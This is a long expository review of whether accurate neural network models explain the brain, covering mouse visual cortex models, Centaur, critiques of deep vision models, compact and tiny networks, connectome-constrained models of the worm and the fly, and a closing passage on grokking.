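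Rival models of language have reproduced the same rhythms in brain activity. In 2016 Nai Ding and colleagues played people four-word sentences at four words a second. The listeners' brain activity had rhythms at four cycles a second, at two (the rate of the phrases) and at one (the rate of the sentences). Many researchers took the slowest rhythm as a sign that the brain builds sentences out of phrases. But Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, point out that very different models produce all three rhythms. One model explicitly represents the relationships between words and phrases. Another uses only lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur near each other, and doesn't represent sentences at all. A rhythm at the sentence rate only shows that something happens once per sentence, such as a verb always coming third.

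Ten Oever and colleagues think researchers can make progress by testing the models on more kinds of data. They cite studies in which people listened to or read natural language, and models that build sentences hierarchically fitted their brain activity better than models that go word by word. Han and colleagues suggest designing images on which rival networks disagree. For example, a network with only local connections shouldn't respond to the combination of two distant parts of an image, whereas a fully connected one might.

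### Inside the model of mouse visual cortex

Researchers can also compare the parts of an accurate model with parts of the brain. Wang and colleagues did some of this with their model of mouse visual cortex, building a version for the mouse studied in the MICrONS project. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project recorded about 75,000 neurons in that mouse, then used electron microscopy to map more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses in the same tissue.

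Wang and colleagues used the model to extract a "functional barcode" for each neuron, a list of numbers that describes how the neuron responds to what the mouse sees. The model had no anatomical data, but the barcodes contained information about each neuron's cell type, the shape of its branches and its connections.

This is good evidence that the model captures real differences between neurons, but weaker evidence that it works internally like the mouse's brain. The barcode summarises how a real neuron responds, and neurons that respond alike may also tend to be of the same type or to connect with each other. Any model that described their responses accurately enough could reveal these relationships, however it was built. Serre and Pavlick accept that the barcodes partly agree with the anatomy but say that they do not show how the circuits compute.

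The model is still useful for studying the mouse's wiring. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers used it to find which changes to an image leave each neuron's response the same, then related those changes to the neuron's synapses. They checked the method in three more mice, and the images they generated with the help of the video model closely matched those from a model fitted directly to the animals' responses to still pictures.

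Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the model's internal units much as a physiologist examines neurons. They showed it moving stripes, dots and lines, and compared the units' responses over time with recordings from mouse retina and V1. They looked separately at the readout and at the two halves of the core, an encoder that extracts features and a recurrent module that combines them over time. They scored each stage with four standard measures of similarity, which averaged:

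| Stage of the model | Similarity to retina | Similarity to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (six layers tested) | 0.26–0.33 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Recurrent module | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Final output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The encoder did not resemble the retina, although Bertram and colleagues had expected it to. Activity in the retina already differs clearly between kinds of pattern, whereas the encoder's first layer mixed them up. Unlike the retina, the encoder also had units that responded strongly to everything. In *Manifolds and Modules*, an earlier version of the work, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) traced these units to padding, the values a convolutional network fills in beyond the edge of an image. The units disappeared when the researchers sampled only from the middle of the image.

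The recurrent module was the most similar to V1, and many of its units preferred a particular direction or orientation, as V1 cells do. The readout was very different because its units fell into separate clusters with nearly identical responses within each, while responses in V1 change gradually from one neuron to the next. The final output regained this gradual variation by adding up many of the readout's specialised features, but too many of its responses were brief bursts at the start of a pattern.

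Wang and colleagues built the model to predict cortex, so its lack of a retina-like stage counts only against the claim that it matches the visual system stage by stage. The wrong timing in its final output is more serious, because the model is supposed to reproduce V1 responses. But Bertram and colleagues studied only one model with a limited set of patterns, and the similarity measures have the weaknesses that Han and colleagues found. One of the four measures gave the first encoder layer a high score because the stripes it was shown repeat regularly, not because the layer works like the retina.

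Bertram and colleagues propose adding recurrence to the model's early stages and limiting the number of features in the readout. If these changes improved predictions of neurons' responses, that would support the idea that more accurate models tend to be more like the brain. If the new model only matched the old one, researchers would have two equally accurate models that work differently.

### Centaur and human choices

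The same dispute has arisen over behaviour. Centaur (2025) is a large language model trained further on data from psychology experiments. It predicts a participant's next choice from their earlier choices and a description of the task in ordinary language. Serre and Pavlick report that it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' established models did, and that it also worked on task variations that were not in its training data. Its internal activity became more similar to human fMRI data after the extra training.

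Critics tested whether Centaur does the tasks in a similar way to people. Some found that its predictions often differ from what people do in well-known psychology experiments. Others removed the task information and found that in some cases Centaur still predicted accurately by relying on patterns in previous choices. For instance, if a participant has pressed the left button on nine of the last ten turns, "left" is a good guess whatever the buttons do. Serre and Pavlick call such strategies "fundamentally incompatible with human decision-making", since a person has to know what the task is.

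The second test shows that a high score on those tasks is poor evidence of understanding them. But Centaur may still use the instructions when it has them, along with the pattern of choices. Researchers could check this by keeping the earlier choices the same and reversing the instructions, so that the button that used to win money now loses it. People would switch buttons, so if Centaur kept predicting the old one, it would be following the pattern.

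Similarity to fMRI data doesn't show that a model works like the brain either. If two systems both register which button a person has been pressing, a linear formula may predict some of one system's activity from the other's, even if they use that information differently.

### The dispute over vision models

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case against inferring too much from accurate models of vision. According to Colaço and colleagues, Bowers's team argues that deep networks fail to capture many findings about how people see. For example, networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Most people see a cat in a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, but a network may classify it as an elephant.

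A failure of this kind is easy to miss in a benchmark of ordinary pictures. Real cats have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network that uses fur can predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Experimenters have to separate the two to find out which one a network or a brain is using.

The modellers have several replies. Colaço and colleagues, who don't take either side, point out that texture bias counts against particular networks as explanations of how people categorise objects, but doesn't show that deep networks can't explain anything about vision. They also say that a model has to be accurate only about the features its makers attribute to the brain. No one thinks, for example, that a layer must have as many units as a brain area has neurons.

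Feather and colleagues can accept the evidence about texture without changing their method, since they could treat it as a reason for harder benchmarks. Their NeuroAI Turing Test can include behaviour, and a network that called the cat an elephant would then fail. But a benchmark catches a mistake only if it includes pictures that expose it, and researchers usually think of those pictures by asking how the network and the brain might differ.

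Some claims of similarity are specific enough to test, such as modellers' frequent claim that a network's successive layers correspond to successive areas of the visual system. Colaço and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Sexton and Love translated brain activity into the activity of a network's layers and tested how well the network then categorised objects. Even activity from early visual areas supported categorisation only when they mapped it to a late layer. This result counts against a simple match between layers and areas, but not against every claim that networks and brains process images in similar ways.

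Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation, so people could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether these networks explain vision. Colaço and colleagues note that people who require an accurate account of the brain's causal structure will probably say that the networks don't explain it, while people who accept a rough account as long as it improves their understanding may say that they do.

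Researchers from both sides are now working on the question together. CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026) lists a debate on 4 August 2026, at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference in New York, about whether researchers who use artificial networks to study the brain have the right methods and theories. Its organisers included Bowers, Lindsay, Martin Schrimpf of Brain-Score, and Jenelle Feather and Aran Nayebi, who both helped propose the NeuroAI Turing Test. A parallel session was about whether networks trained to predict develop models of the world, the question behind the orbit experiment.

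### Results that would change people's minds

Serre and Pavlick conclude that foundation models alone will not transform neuroscience. They warn that researchers may replace one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. They also doubt that larger models and more data will lead to the brain's mechanisms, because evolution and development shaped brains under constraints that artificial networks don't share. In their view, even a simulation whose output nobody could distinguish from recordings of a real brain would show only that the model predicts well.

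But they think a network that works differently from the brain can still help neuroscientists by suggesting hypotheses. For example, researchers can make a language model turn "good" into "bad" by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity, and the same pattern produces opposites in other contexts. If people's brains store meanings in a similar way, the difference between the brain activity for "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference for other pairs of opposites. Researchers could test this with brain imaging or electrodes, and the result would be informative whether or not the language model is a good model of the brain.

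Serre and Pavlick are right that prediction alone isn't enough, at least when the predictions concern an undisturbed system. Han and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence for this, because the standard comparisons sometimes favored the wrong design even under better conditions than any brain experiment offers. The orbit experiment shows that an accurate network can miss the underlying law, but not how often this happens.

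The most useful experiment would start with several networks that predict V1 activity equally well but have different internal structures. Researchers would use each network to predict how silencing a particular type of inhibitory cell affects other neurons, then test those predictions in animals whose data were not used to build the networks. Each network's makers would have to specify beforehand which part of it corresponds to the silenced cells, because otherwise they could pick whichever part gave the right answer.

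If only one network made accurate forecasts, sceptics would have good reason to accept that it works like V1 in that respect. If the networks with the best scores on ordinary recordings also regularly best predicted the effects of interventions, sceptics would have to accept that those scores are a reliable sign of similarity. Mehrer and colleagues took a step towards such evidence by predicting how electrical currents would shift monkeys' choices, but a current excites many cells at once, so the results are weak evidence about any one cell type.

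If all the networks failed, or if their success was unrelated to their scores on ordinary recordings, modellers should stop treating those scores as evidence of a shared mechanism, though they could still use the networks to predict responses to pictures. If networks with clearly different internal mechanisms all predicted the effects of silencing correctly, the experiment would support whatever the networks have in common, and researchers would need another intervention to choose between them.

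## Must an accurate model be hard to understand?

The networks that best predict responses in the visual cortex usually have millions of parameters, while models simple enough for a neuroscientist to work through on paper usually predict them badly. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that a model of what neurons compute can never be both accurate and easy to understand. If she is right, further progress in prediction won't bring progress in understanding the brain.

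She makes this claim about encoding models and decoders, but not about networks whose parts are meant to correspond to parts of the brain.

### From adding arrows to training networks

One of her two cases is the motor cortex. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published the population vector algorithm, which estimates the direction of an intended arm movement. It treats each neuron as an arrow that points in the direction for which the neuron fires most. For a movement in direction θ, it assumes that a neuron with preferred direction θᵢ fires at

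rate = b + m cos(θ − θᵢ)

where b is the neuron's baseline rate and m is how strongly direction affects it. The decoder multiplies each arrow by the neuron's rate minus b, then adds up the arrows.

Suppose b is 20 spikes a second, m is 10, and four neurons prefer right, up, left and down. During a movement 30 degrees above rightward, they fire at about 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 spikes a second. Their arrows add up to 17.3 units right and 10 units up, which is 30 degrees above rightward, the correct direction.

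The algorithm also assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread, which is false. If a fifth neuron also preferred right, the total would be 26 units to the right and 10 upwards, and the decoder would output 21 degrees. Anyone who knows the method can see that the extra neuron shifts the output to the right. Researchers used the algorithm for nearly three decades despite its false assumptions. Chirimuuta cites a finding that the uneven spread does little harm when the decoder controls a movement in real time.

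Later decoders based on the Kalman filter still assumed a linear relationship between neural activity and movement. They combined each new reading with a prediction of where the movement was heading, which smoothed out noise. David Sussillo and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to turn activity into movement without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. Users reached targets faster with it, and its performance suffered less when the recordings changed from day to day. But the researchers couldn't tell how a higher firing rate in one group of cells would change the predicted movement without running the network.

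Models of the visual system changed in a similar way. Early models of the retina and V1 added up the light in the excitatory and inhibitory parts of a receptive field and converted the total into a firing rate. They predicted responses to dots and bars but not to photographs. Later models added simple formulas for how neurons affect one another, such as divisive normalisation, but still predicted responses to natural images poorly.

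Convolutional networks did much better. Chirimuuta discusses two of them. Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained one on a retina's responses to 25 minutes of moving images. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, by Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), describes the other, which models V1. Even when trained only on white noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television, the retina network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, something earlier models could not do.

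According to Chirimuuta, the older models are easier to understand because

- researchers can draw them as a simple circuit,
- they state an assumption about what the neurons represent,
- their output is roughly proportional to their input, and
- their makers can write down the whole function from input to output.

The networks lack all four features, and she thinks they lack them for the same reason that they predict well. The neurons compute a complicated nonlinear function, which a network can approximate closely but a simple formula can't. She accepts that better methods may reveal more about what happens inside a network. But its full equations would have so many nonlinear terms that nobody could see how changing one would affect the result.

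She adds that a network doesn't explain why neurons compute one function rather than another. Efficient coding offers a reason for normalisation, for example, but researchers can't compare a function with the theory until they can state the function.

### Can a false model provide understanding?

Chirimuuta argues that simpler models can provide more understanding even if they are false, because understanding doesn't require a true or even approximately true description. A model that reproduced the whole truth about the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain, so people need models that leave some things out and distort others. She points out that scientists kept using the population vector algorithm, which assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread, after they had found that they aren't.

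This is similar to de Regt's view, and it raises the same problem as phlogiston, since people can also reason easily with a theory that misleads them. The decoder suggests a way to tell the cases apart, because its users can say which assumption is false, which way the error goes and when it matters. They also rely on the fact that many neurons in the motor cortex fire more for some directions than for others. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth could say that the algorithm provides understanding only through this fact and knowledge of where the rest fails.

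Chirimuuta also rejects redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control, a proposal she attributes to Bashivan and colleagues, among others. She would prefer scientists to decide openly whether to keep intelligible models that predict less well.

### Understanding the model or understanding the brain

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that complex models are harder to understand, but deny that scientists therefore learn less about the brain from them. Neuroscientists want to understand phenomena such as colour vision, and a model is only a means to that. Someone who partly understands an accurate model might know more about the phenomenon than someone who fully understands a crude one.

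They give the example of a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model is x₁ + x₂, which he can calculate perfectly. Alice's model contains all five factors, but in her head she can only manage 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄, and she sometimes mixes up the numbers. Suppose the fifth factor has a weight of 0.1 and every factor equals 10. The correct answer is 27, Bob gets 20, and Alice gets 26 if she makes no mistakes. Even if a mistake changed her answer by several units, she would still be closer than Bob.

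The example shows that people can learn more from a model they only partly grasp. But Alice's model is linear, a weighted sum of five terms, so she can tell at once what doubling x₁ would do. The example doesn't show that anyone could partly grasp a network with millions of parameters in a similar way. Crook and Kästner themselves say that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question.

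They distinguish two reasons why networks are hard to understand. Training doesn't provide an explanation of how the network works, and any explanation that researchers later find may be long. Analysing the network can solve the first problem. On the second, they argue that scientists always combine many models with graphs, diagrams and written accounts, each of which helps them interpret the others.

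For example, Crook and Kästner describe a 2022 study in which Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory. In some networks, synapses briefly changed strength after use. Both kinds of network coped with distractions, but the performance of those with changeable synapses fell more gradually as they lost synapses, and their activity was more like activity in the monkey prefrontal cortex. Someone can learn from this comparison that brief changes in synapses may protect memory against damage, without knowing in detail how either network works.

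This is a good argument against Chirimuuta's conclusion that better prediction won't improve understanding, but it doesn't rule out her narrower claim that the most accurate single model will be harder to understand than a less accurate one.

### Weak evidence that a model matches its target

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that weak evidence connecting a model to its target, not the model's opacity, limits understanding. She calls this problem link uncertainty. Crook and Kästner use her term for doubts about how a model's internals relate to the phenomenon.

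The one-unit model of gaze holding supports Sullivan's view. A person can solve its equation by hand but can't use it to work out how a drug that blocks inhibition between the two sides would affect a patient. Researchers need measurements of the circuit for that, and making the model simpler would not help.

However, weak evidence can be harder to improve when a model is opaque. If researchers don't know what a part of a network does, they don't know what to look for in the brain as its counterpart. One advantage of a small accurate model is that researchers can derive a specific claim from it and test that claim on an animal.

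### Networks with one to four units

A small network can predict what an animal will choose. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted very small networks to the choices of individual animals and people in six tasks. In the simplest, a monkey chooses between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. The odds swap without warning, and the monkey has to detect the swap from its rewards. The data included 15,500 trials from two monkeys and 33,957 trials of a more complicated task from four rats.

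Each network received the animal's last choice, what that choice led to and whether it brought a reward. The network then updated its units and gave the probability of each possible next choice. On held-out trials, the small networks predicted the animals' choices better than any of the more than 30 standard models the researchers tried, and about as well as larger networks. Two units were enough to model the monkeys and the rats, but the networks needed four for mice doing a harder task, in which the consequences of each choice also changed from time to time.

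These networks are small in an unusual sense. One with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a standard model. What makes it easy to study is how few quantities it carries from one trial to the next. If there is only one, researchers can use the animal's preference between options A and B,

L = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

When L is 0 the animal has no preference, and when L is 2 it chooses A about 88% of the time. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L after each trial against the value of L before it. In the monkeys' task, the monkey chooses A or B and either gets a reward or doesn't. That makes four possible events, so four curves show the whole strategy.

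The plot for one monkey showed that, after an unrewarded choice, the monkey moved towards having no preference between A and B. An animal that had worked out how the odds swap would treat an unrewarded choice of A like a rewarded choice of B. The monkey's behaviour was therefore closer to gradual trial-and-error learning.

A two-unit network suggested a new rule. Standard models assume that the value an animal gives to an option drifts towards zero when the option fails. In the network, it drifted towards the value of the other option. A simple version of the rule is

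new value of A = old value of A + α(value of B − old value of A)

where α sets the speed. If A is worth 0.8, B is worth 0.4 and α is 0.25, one failure reduces the value of A to 0.7. Drift towards zero would reduce it to 0.6. After enough failures, drift towards zero would also make A worth less than B, so the animal would come to prefer B. Under the new rule, failures of A could only bring the animal close to having no preference.

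Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did. This is strong evidence that they had understood an important part of the network, because the idea still worked outside it.

They also tested the method on simulated learners whose rules they knew. The small networks predicted these learners as well as the true rules did, and the best network had the same number of changing quantities as the true model.

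UC San Diego's *How do we reach decisions* quotes Mattar as saying that the team found strategies "that scientists have overlooked for decades". The paper itself is more cautious, saying that the improvements in prediction were sometimes small and that several strategies reflect established principles, such as an adaptive learning rate. The networks also predict only choices, so they don't show which neurons store or update the values.

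### Compact models of neurons in V4

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues tested whether small models could also predict neurons' responses. They first built a network with 60 million parameters to predict the responses of V4 neurons in macaque monkeys, then made models with about 5,000 times fewer parameters. An earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), describes 44 recording sessions with three monkeys. Each session involved about 50 neurons and 2,000 images, and the researchers set aside four sessions for testing.

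They could not simply train a small network on the recordings. When they tried, it overfitted and explained only 11% of the variance in a typical neuron's responses, after correction for noise. Instead they used the large network to predict responses to 12 million images and trained a small network to copy those predictions. They then removed filters that contributed little, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5% compared with the large network. The preprint reports these results, from which the approximate sizes of the smaller models follow:

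| Model | Parameters | Variance explained in a typical neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained to recognise objects | About 6 million | 45% |
| Large network trained on V4 | 60 million | 60% |
| Compact model of one neuron | About 12,000 | 55% |

A typical compact model had 164 filters, few enough to show in one diagram, while the large network had about 150,000.

Cowley and colleagues then tested the compact models on new recordings from monkeys. They used each model to search 500,000 photographs for the one that should excite its neuron most. The chosen photographs produced responses about 2.4 times as strong as random photographs did, and images synthesised for the same purpose produced responses about 2.5 times as strong. The models had predicted a larger gap between the synthesised images and the best photographs, so they overestimated responses to unnatural images. The researchers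 also made barely visible changes to photographs, and the neurons' responses rose or fell strongly, as the models had predicted.

The models were also small enough for Cowley and colleagues to see how they worked. They had similar filters in their early stages, then combined the filters' outputs in different ways, a step the researchers call consolidation. If V4 works like this, a neuron that responds most to dots and one that responds most to curves start with the same features but combine them differently. The researchers examined this step in a dot-detecting model and proposed a circuit that physiologists can look for in real neurons.

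The circuit is a hypothesis until someone tests it, because another small network with a different internal design might match the large network's predictions equally well.

Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues found that a network with two convolutional layers was sufficient to model V1 in both mice and monkeys, and that the first layer could have just 16 filters (MouseLand, *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*). They then built a separate "minimodel" for each neuron, and these minimodels matched the best larger models.

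### Automated searches for readable models

Ji-An and colleagues had to study their networks after training to find out what the networks had learned. Other researchers try to train networks to be easier to understand. Training penalises a disentangled recurrent network for carrying information from one trial to the next, so the network keeps only information that improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

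Liu et al. (2024) applied this method to monkeys playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. The resulting models fitted the monkeys' behaviour better than classic models. In these models, the behaviour was a mixture of short-term tactics against the opponent and slow habits, such as repeating past choices and favouring choices that had been rewarded.

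Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, used a different kind of automation. They trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make in a cognitive task, as well as their successes. Errors are informative because networks that solve the same task may still fail in different ways. The networks' activity correctly predicted some general features of earlier recordings from macaques, which is evidence of a link to the brain. But someone still has to interpret the dynamics that training produces.

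A search can also produce a formula or a short computer program. People don't automatically understand a model because they can read it in a few lines, and short descriptions can be misleading. For example, one law that symbolic regression produced in the orbit experiment was only a line long but was wrong.

Even a short rule that is exactly right can be hard to reason with. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 changes at each step according to

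new x = 4x(1 − x)

On average, each step doubles a small difference between two starting values. A difference of one millionth therefore grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, by which point the two values are unrelated. Someone can memorise the rule in seconds but still cannot tell what x will be after 20 steps without calculating it.

Programs can also seem clearer than they are because of their labels. If a variable is named "confidence", readers may assume that it represents the animal's confidence, but the program's accuracy in predicting choices doesn't establish that. Researchers could test whether people understand the program by asking them to predict what it would do if the rewards were reversed or a line were deleted, then running the changed version to check. To test whether the program describes the animal, they would have to reverse the rewards in a real experiment.

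### Do the successes depend on simple tasks and single neurons?

The compact V4 models count against a strict version of the trade-off, because they were smaller and more accurate than ResNet50. They also worked with photographs, although Chirimuuta had expected the trade-off to be most noticeable in natural conditions. The models were less accurate than the large network, but only by five percentage points. For some animals in the choice tasks there was no trade-off, because there wasn't enough data to fit additional units and adding them made predictions worse.

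The trade-off was clearer in people. Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to three human tasks with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants. Networks with two to four units still did better than standard models with the same number of changing quantities, but the most accurate networks had 5 to 20 units. A strategy with 20 changing quantities can't be drawn as a few curves. For networks with more than two units, the researchers summarised each step with a linear formula, which is easier to read but only approximate. They say that low numbers of units are to be expected in simple tasks with two choices, and that the method may be difficult to extend to more complex tasks.

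For neurons, much of the simplicity comes from modelling one cell at a time. The large V4 network was trained on roughly 2,000 neurons. Separate compact models of that many neurons would have about 24 million parameters in total, so the reduction in size would be much less than 5,000-fold. Researchers could lower the total by sharing the early filters between models, but they would still have to describe how each neuron combines them. In the V1 network that predicted many neurons together, the first layer could be very small but the second had to be large. This suggests that the population is more complicated than any single neuron in it.

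Researchers also needed the large networks to find some of the small ones. The human participants made only 150 to 200 choices each, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small one for each person to copy it. When they tried this on a mouse, they needed only 350 trials to do better than the best standard model, instead of about 3,000 without the large network. The V4 models also depended on copying a large network. In these cases an opaque model helped researchers find one they could understand, as Crook and Kästner would expect.

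## What access to every part of a network has explained

When neuroscientists can't explain a circuit, they can usually blame missing data, since they rarely record every neuron or know all the connections between them. Researchers can test whether missing data is the problem by studying animals whose wiring they have mapped and artificial networks in which they can read every weight and change any unit. If complete data made a network easy to explain, the obstacle in neuroscience would mostly be a lack of measurements.

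### The worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its nearly complete connectome since 1986. However, Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the functions of many of these neurons are still unknown.

Part of the reason is that a connectome shows which neurons are connected and by how many synapses, but often not whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is or how fast it acts. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) adds that maps of the worm often miss gap junctions, pores that let current pass directly between cells.

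Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts which neurons affect each other. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and calcium imaging to see which others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms and found a consistent response in 1,310 pairs, or 6%. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, but many directly connected pairs showed no effect.

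A signal can also travel by indirect routes, so the researchers simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the connectome and signs from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with large simulated responses tended to have larger real ones. But the simulation predicted response sizes less accurately than giving every pair the average response would have. The researchers then adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their measurements as well as possible, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

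This suggests that some signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons also release neuropeptides, molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells that have no synapse with the releasing neuron. In mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of neuropeptide connections, based on which cells make each peptide and which have receptors for it.

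The worm's connectome was therefore far from a complete dataset. Randi and colleagues' atlas of measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy. But the worms were immobilised, and the response for the same pair of neurons could vary in size and even in sign from trial to trial. A table of responses also doesn't explain how a worm finds food, just as a table of lesions didn't explain how the microprocessor ran *Donkey Kong*.

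### Adding a task to the fly's wiring

If the connectome leaves a cell's properties open, researchers can try to infer them from what the circuit has to do. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage V of each neuron changes according to

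τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + input from light + sum of ± sN[V′]₊ over its input neurons

Here τ is how slowly the neuron responds, V₀ is its resting voltage, V′ is the voltage of an input neuron, N is the number of synapses from that neuron and s is the strength of one synapse. As in the ring equation, [ ]₊ sets negative values to zero. Only the light-sensitive cells receive input from light.

The connectome supplied N, and data on neurotransmitters and receptors supplied the sign. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type have the same τ and V₀, and that s is the same for every connection between two given types. This left 734 unknown numbers, which they set by training the network to estimate motion in short film clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

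They trained 50 models this way and compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Together, the models predicted the right preference for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had measured it. They also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones, as they do in real flies.

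The wiring alone predicted only some of the cells' response properties. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full connectome but chose the unknown parameters at random, the models still predicted which cells respond more strongly to brightening and which to darkening. They were poor at predicting which cells are selective for the direction of motion and which direction each of those cells responds to most.

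Even the wiring and the task together left some questions open. In real flies, a subtype called T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 trained models fell into three groups:

| T4c cells in the model | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| Have no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups' errors differ by less than 0.4%, so the task could hardly help a researcher choose between opposite answers.

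The models also showed how their opposite predictions arise. In the models that match the fly, a bright edge excites a T4c cell through inputs from the centre of its receptive field and inhibits it, after a delay, through Mi4 cells with receptive fields slightly higher up. An upward-moving edge reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. A downward-moving edge triggers the inhibition first, which then cancels the excitation. In the models with the wrong direction, Mi4 cells and another type of inhibitory input, Mi9, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Keeping only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion also gives the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, so one measurement is enough to determine all three.

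*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, supports both findings with theory. They trained one simulated network to copy another with the same wiring but different cell properties, and found that the wiring often did not determine the network's activity. Recording a small subset of neurons could remove this ambiguity, according to the summary of a 2024 van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar on the work.

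The density of a network's wiring also affects how well it predicts activity. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and task. The predicted and true activity of a typical unit correlated at 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, compared with 0.38 when 80% existed. Sparse wiring leaves fewer connection strengths to estimate, which is encouraging because real nervous systems are usually sparsely connected.

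Researchers can sometimes work out what neurons do from their wiring, without training a model. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's connectome to predict that six little-studied cell types respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. He relied on what biologists already knew about visual systems, so this approach is harder to apply to circuits whose purpose is unknown.

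### Models with the same wiring can disagree

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested whether the 50 models that Lappalainen and colleagues released work in the same way. He searched each model for a small set of cell types that could produce the direction preferences of T4 and T5, and found such a set in only 25. Silencing T4 and T5 altogether nearly abolished the measured ability to estimate motion in 40 models but did less damage in the other ten. An explanation of one model may therefore be wrong about another with the same wiring and task, and so may also be wrong about the fly.

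The models also failed to reproduce a fly's response to an illusion of motion. When a fly sees a stationary pattern of stripes that each fade gradually from light to dark, it turns as if the pattern were moving. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would signal motion in the direction the fly turns, both for this pattern and for its reverse. Only three models did so for the pattern, three for its reverse, and none for both.

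Unmeasured cell properties can also mislead researchers who want to know whether the wiring matters. These researchers often compare a model that has the real connectome with the same model after its connections are shuffled, and conclude that the wiring is important if the real one works better. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that modellers usually adjust the unknown properties until the model works with the real wiring, then use the same properties for the shuffled version, which biases the comparison in favour of the real wiring.

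Liu tested a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment. In the model, Kenyon cells respond to smells and pass signals to output neurons. Accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real connections than with shuffled ones when Liu adjusted the cell properties for the real connections, and also when Liu adjusted them separately for each version. When Liu allowed only properties consistent with measurements from flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real connections.

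The result depended on what fraction of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Since flies do learn, the fault is probably in the model rather than in the fly's connections.

Other claims held in every version of the test. Keeping dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the fly's compass needed its real wiring pattern to maintain a bump of activity. The second result supports the ring attractor because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of cell properties. However, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two maps of the same circuit can differ about as much as two flies do, enough to break a model trained on one of them.

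### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers studying the worm and the fly can still blame puzzling results on what they haven't measured. Lindsay notes that papers often explain away such results by mentioning brain chemicals or inputs from unrecorded regions. Researchers can't do that with an artificial network, because it has no unrecorded regions.

The most complete explanation of a trained network is of one that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, going back to 0 after 112. For example, the right answer to 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

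The network first memorised the sums it was trained on, and only much later began to get new ones right. This delayed improvement is called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) says that networks usually become simpler inside during grokking, as if a compact rule were replacing a list of memorised examples.

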